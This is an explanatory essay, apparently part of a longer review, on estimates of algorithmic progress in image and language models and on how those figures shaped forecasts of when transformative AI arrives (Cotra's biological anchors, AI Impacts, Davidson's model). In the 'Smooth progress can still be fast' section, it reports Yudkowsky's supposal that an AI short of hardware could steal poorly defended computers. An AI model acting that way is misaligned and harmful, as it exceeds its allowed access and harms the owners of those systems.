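A low target makes algorithmic progress look slow, because old networks could have reached it with only a little more compute. With a high enough target, an old network might never get there on any budget, and the gain looks almost unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, raised this objection to the 16-month figure. They estimated that the compute required halves every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. (These accuracies count only a network's first guess, on which AlexNet scores about 63%.)

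The range is more than tenfold, but nearly all of it comes from the last step, at an accuracy slightly above what recent top networks had reached without extra training data. The choice of target accuracy matters much less between 60% and 84%.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target accuracy by fitting a formula to the published results of more than a hundred networks. The formula predicts accuracy from the year, the compute and the amount of data. Its fitted coefficients are 0.159 for a year of progress and 0.154 for a unit of log compute, so one year is worth 0.159/0.154 ≈ 1.03 units, or e^1.03 ≈ 2.8 times as much compute. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave a somewhat lower average, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every 9 months, a gain of 2.5 times a year.

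The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it includes Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that they found faster progress mainly because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. Their table doesn't support this, since it gives a halving time of under 8 months even at about that accuracy. They also point to better software for GPUs, but this mostly makes each operation faster rather than reducing the number of operations. Much of the gap between 9 and 16 months remains unexplained.

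### Language models and the effect of scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text, and estimated how much of the improvement came from larger models, more data and better algorithms. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. OpenAI's figure of 16 months falls outside this interval.

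This rate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that large. Budgets also grew as algorithms improved, which makes their effects hard to separate, and some new methods may help only large models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this last possibility by training small models with and without the main innovations. Together, these innovations made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

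The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the amounts of compute used in 2023 and get a 352-fold gain from early Transformers, another 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year.

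Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so this is a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope changes the answer a lot. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. The direct evidence that gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for either total.

OpenAI's figure may be lower than the later ones partly because AlexNet's training run was tiny by modern standards, at under 3 × 10^17 operations. For language models trained with 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. The same inventions can therefore produce very different rates of progress for developers with small and huge budgets.

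The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

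### Newer estimates

Image recognition and word prediction are narrow measures of what current AI systems can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test. Epoch AI estimates from this scale and data on training compute that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The scores reflect finished models, so the estimate also includes improvements in the later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues excluded.

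MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute so inefficiently that later developers could easily beat them. The estimate may well describe how quickly others can match a leading model with less compute, which is different from how quickly the best methods improve.

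| Source | What becomes cheaper | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Hardware, for comparison | 24 months | 1.4x |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training language models at the largest scales | 11 months | 2.1x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image-recognition networks | 9 months | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues | Training language models to predict text | 8 months | 2.8x |
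| Epoch AI | Training to a given general capability | 4.6 months | 6x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 2–3 months | 16–60x |

Falling prices reflect more than better algorithms. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of running a model with a given capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. For openly available models on one science test, better algorithms account for only about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for hardware. Hernandez and Brown had noticed a similar gap in training costs. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the tenfold gain in compute efficiency had taken about four years. Cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips also lowered the cost.

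In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published another measure, pretraining loss. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. This can't be added to the table as a sevenfold gain in efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute.

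In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. His colleague Sam McCandlish reportedly said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This suggests that algorithmic progress has been fast, but an upper limit on compute isn't enough to calculate a rate. That calculation requires each model's performance and training compute, and the leading companies usually keep their compute figures secret.

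## How were the figures used in forecasts about AI?

Forecasters used the figures to debate how abruptly very capable AI would arrive, and when. On the first question, they cited Grace's finding that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates as evidence about what drives progress. An influential 2020 forecast of when such AI would arrive drew on OpenAI's 16-month doubling time. It assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but later estimates are closer to 200%.

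### Hanson's puzzle

Robin Hanson read an early draft of Grace's survey on a mailing list about the intelligence explosion, according to MIRI. Computers had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, faster progress than in almost any other useful technology, and he was struck that algorithms seemed to improve at a rate within a factor of two of that. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that huge companies develop chips through coordinated internal research, while many small groups write algorithms and copy each other's ideas. He still thought the two rates probably shared a cause.

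Hanson considered four explanations for why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. The first was that both are digital, which might make them easier to reason about formally, but many digital technologies improve much more slowly. The second was that better software tools might speed up both, and the third was that better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible. Neither of these matched what he had heard about the two fields. He favored the fourth, that better hardware leads to better algorithms. On this account, researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but need computation to explore them, so faster machines let them find more ideas that work.

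He later added a variant, in which some algorithms are efficient on large problems but have a large fixed overhead, so they are worth using only on fast machines. People may have known about these algorithms long before they could use them.

Single processors were no longer improving as quickly as before, but machines with many processors were. The theory therefore predicted that algorithms that can split their work among processors would keep improving at the same rate, while others would improve more slowly. It also implied "less prospect for self-improving algorithms making huge gains", because an AI that rewrote its own code on a fixed set of machines would soon run short of ideas that it had enough computing power to test.

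Commenters on the post disagreed about the cause. One gave much of the credit to specialized programming languages and to compilers, which translate code for the machine. Another, who had worked with a designer of chip-making software, thought Hanson underrated the role of algorithms in hardware. Engineers need software to lay out a modern chip, to compensate for quantum effects and to search images of the finished chip for defects. If that is right, hardware and algorithms each help improve the other, and an AI that wrote better algorithms would get better hardware too.

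Neural networks fit Hanson's variant fairly well. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of the designs behind deep learning decades earlier, but these became competitive only with more compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also support the variant, since the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The similar growth rates alone do not support it, because growth in the number of researchers in both fields could also explain the similarity.

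### Smooth progress can still be fast

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky responded to arguments that bottlenecks would limit AI progress. He wrote that a rational agent looks for ways around whatever limits it, whereas a heap of uranium will not push out an inserted control rod. An AI short of hardware could earn money to rent more, design better chips or steal poorly defended computers. He therefore wanted forecasters to study the underlying causes of growth instead of drawing analogies with past events.

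His other objection is that past trends depend on who did the research. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2004 why Moore's law should continue at the same rate after AI had matched human intelligence. AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people could spend thousands of subjective years on new computing technology. Kurzweil replied that this faster research was what would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had this backwards, because human thinking produces Moore's law and the trend should change when something else starts doing the thinking.

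A smooth record is still some evidence that no single team will leap far ahead, but it says little about speed. Suppose the efficiency of an AI's algorithms doubles in one year, and that each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The second doubling takes six months and the third takes three. All further doublings, however many, would fit within two years of the start, although no step is bigger than a factor of two. (In reality, some physical limit would intervene.)

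### The search for jumps

An easier question to answer is how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until April 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts counted a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It called a jump "robust" if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke from it.

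The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons. Over a thousand years, the best explosives had risen from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight.

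Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound, because it had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, though by looser standards. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but not that common.

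Her account of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete for the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Anyone who followed airplane speeds, and not just crossing times, could have predicted the jump. AI could cause a similar jump if it improved gradually at research but had little effect until it could complete whole projects alone.

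Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and said it needed checking.

What counts as a discontinuity depends on the curve the researcher extrapolates. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. An intelligence explosion that followed a hyperbola from the start might contain no discontinuity by this method.

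Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier entries to the ImageNet contest. That result is weak because the contest began in 2010, so the trend rested on only two years of results.

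A threshold in years is also much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, so a ten-year jump would have required a program 500 points stronger than expected, enough to score about 95% against its rivals. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, ten years of progress is a factor of about 180. A company with a method 20 times as efficient as anyone else's would have an enormous advantage, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump.

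These trends also do not isolate progress in algorithms, since better hardware raises chess ratings and image-recognition scores too. A sudden rise may come from a bigger budget, and a better algorithm may go unnoticed in a steady trend if it arrived while hardware was stagnating. AI Impacts knew of this problem and, in a list of research projects quoted in *Discontinuous Progress*, called it particularly important to find out whether recent Go programs had made a jump in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware".

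### Cotra's falling requirement

The important work in the debate about timing was a long draft report released in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

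Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She then assumed that this requirement would fall as algorithms improved, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would let developers buy more compute. In her forecast, transformative AI becomes affordable when a developer can buy as much compute as the training requires.

She had no direct way to estimate the requirement, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Her central estimates ranged from about 10^28 operations to about 10^41. For three of the anchors, she imagined training a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain, and varied how long it takes to find out whether a change to the network has helped. Each anchor had its own halving time and its own cap on how far algorithms could ever reduce the requirement:

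| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight | Halving time | Cap on reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within minutes | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
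| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after weeks or years | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The caps differ because, if the methods of 2020 could produce transformative AI with little compute, they must already be fairly good and have less room to improve.

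To estimate halving times, Cotra started from OpenAI's 16 months for image recognition and 13 months for integer programming. She didn't examine Grace's survey in detail, since most of it predated deep learning and its results were hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought Grace's six domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

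She then lengthened these times, for three reasons. Large groups of researchers could work directly on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which probably made progress on them unusually fast. Nobody had yet trained transformative AI, so researchers could not work on it in the same way, and any progress would have to carry over from other tasks. And the total requirement for transformative AI might halve only after progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

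Cotra made the adjustment by judgment, and wrote that there was "massive room" to disagree with it. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) estimates that she multiplied the measured halving times by about 1.7.

Over 20 years, a halving time of 16 months gives 15 halvings, which reduces the compute requirement about 33,000-fold. A halving time of three years gives 6.7 halvings, which reduces it about 100-fold. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, so falling prices would take about 21 years to make up for the 8.3 halvings lost to slower algorithmic progress.

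But her caps limit the effect. A 33,000-fold reduction is more than she allowed for any anchor except evolution. On the short-horizon anchor, a 16-month halving time would reach the cap of a 100-fold reduction in about nine years, after which algorithms would contribute nothing more.

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her own median to 2050.

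### Was the rate too slow?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about some of the same quantities. They expected efficiency on ImageNet to double every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, which is faster than Cotra's rate for transformative AI. But when Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, because the superforecasters expected much slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of compute. Lengthening their halving time by the same factor of 1.7 hardly changed the result, perhaps partly because of the caps.

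In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reached a different conclusion about how much algorithms matter. He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared the forecast with Epoch AI's newer data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had forecast 3.6-fold. Algorithms had become 3.0 times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times that the forecasts assumed.

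On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. OpenAI's unadjusted figure would have given an improvement of 1.7 times a year, so about a third of the error on algorithms came from Cotra's adjustment and two thirds from the measurement she started with.

Alexander blames the error on AlexNet, which he considers too easy a target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give that explanation little support. The error is evidence, though, against Cotra's first argument, that narrow benchmarks exaggerate progress. Her argument about transfer is harder to test, because the newer rates come from models that people have trained, and there is no training compute to compare for a task that no model can yet do.

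When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what people can. This result is good evidence that the inputs mattered, but much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030. In Cotra's model, a threefold annual gain would reach the cap on the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years.

Other critics had noticed this weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had used a single fixed rate. A range of rates would have given more weight to early dates.

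Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world.

### A different route

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay. He argued that no one can draw a graph of how much researchers know about building AI, or of how much compute AI would need at each level of knowledge. He thought Cotra's halving time was a free parameter that could produce almost any date. He also expected her compute estimate to be too high, because researchers look for the cheapest way to reach the next milestone. If AGI arrived as late as 2040, he argued, they would get there by a method nobody had thought of in 2020, not by a more efficient version of the approach to building AI that Cotra had assumed.

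He tested the idea against history. Cotra's rates implied that algorithms had become only about 50 times as efficient since before deep learning. If so, he argued, anyone should be able to reproduce the best AI of 2021 with the old techniques and 50 times the compute, which he found absurd. Alexander, discussing the dispute in 2022, took his point to be that Cotra had allowed for normal progress in algorithms but not for paradigm shifts.

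Later measurements partly support Yudkowsky here. The gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the largest language models, over 3,000-fold, is far above 50-fold, though their estimates for small models are not. But Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant, and Alexander judged that none had done so by early 2026. Progress still looked like a multiplier on compute, though a larger one than Cotra had assumed.

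Cotra had allowed for unknown methods to some extent. She thought her model probably underestimated the chance of transformative AI at later dates, because the field would have found other routes by then. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If training one giant model with known methods would work by some date, a cheaper method can only make that date earlier. This defense is reasonable, but it supports using the model to estimate a latest date, whereas Cotra took her median date almost directly from it.

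### When AI does the research

Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress as a steady trend that continues regardless of who does the research. Davidson replaced the trend with a growth model from economics, in which progress depends on how much effort goes into research and gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and AI can supply some of the effort. This change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

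*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, built on Cotra's. Both used her method to estimate the compute needed for AGI, then divided AI research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Effective compute, which Hernandez and Brown had introduced as a speculative extra, is central to these models, though newer measurements have mostly replaced the early growth rates.

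In the simplest model of this kind, the result depends on how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the number is above one, AI that does its own research improves faster and faster, while if it is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. If efficiency has been doubling every 16 months, the number is 1.5 if research effort doubled every two years over the same period, but 0.75 if effort doubled every year. The same measured rate of progress is therefore compatible with acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the growth of effort, for which Grace had found little data.

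This calculation also assumes that researchers, human or artificial, are the only scarce input. Davidson's model and GATE also include the compute available for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Hanson suspected in 2013, a large increase in artificial researchers would speed up progress much less than one would expect from their number.
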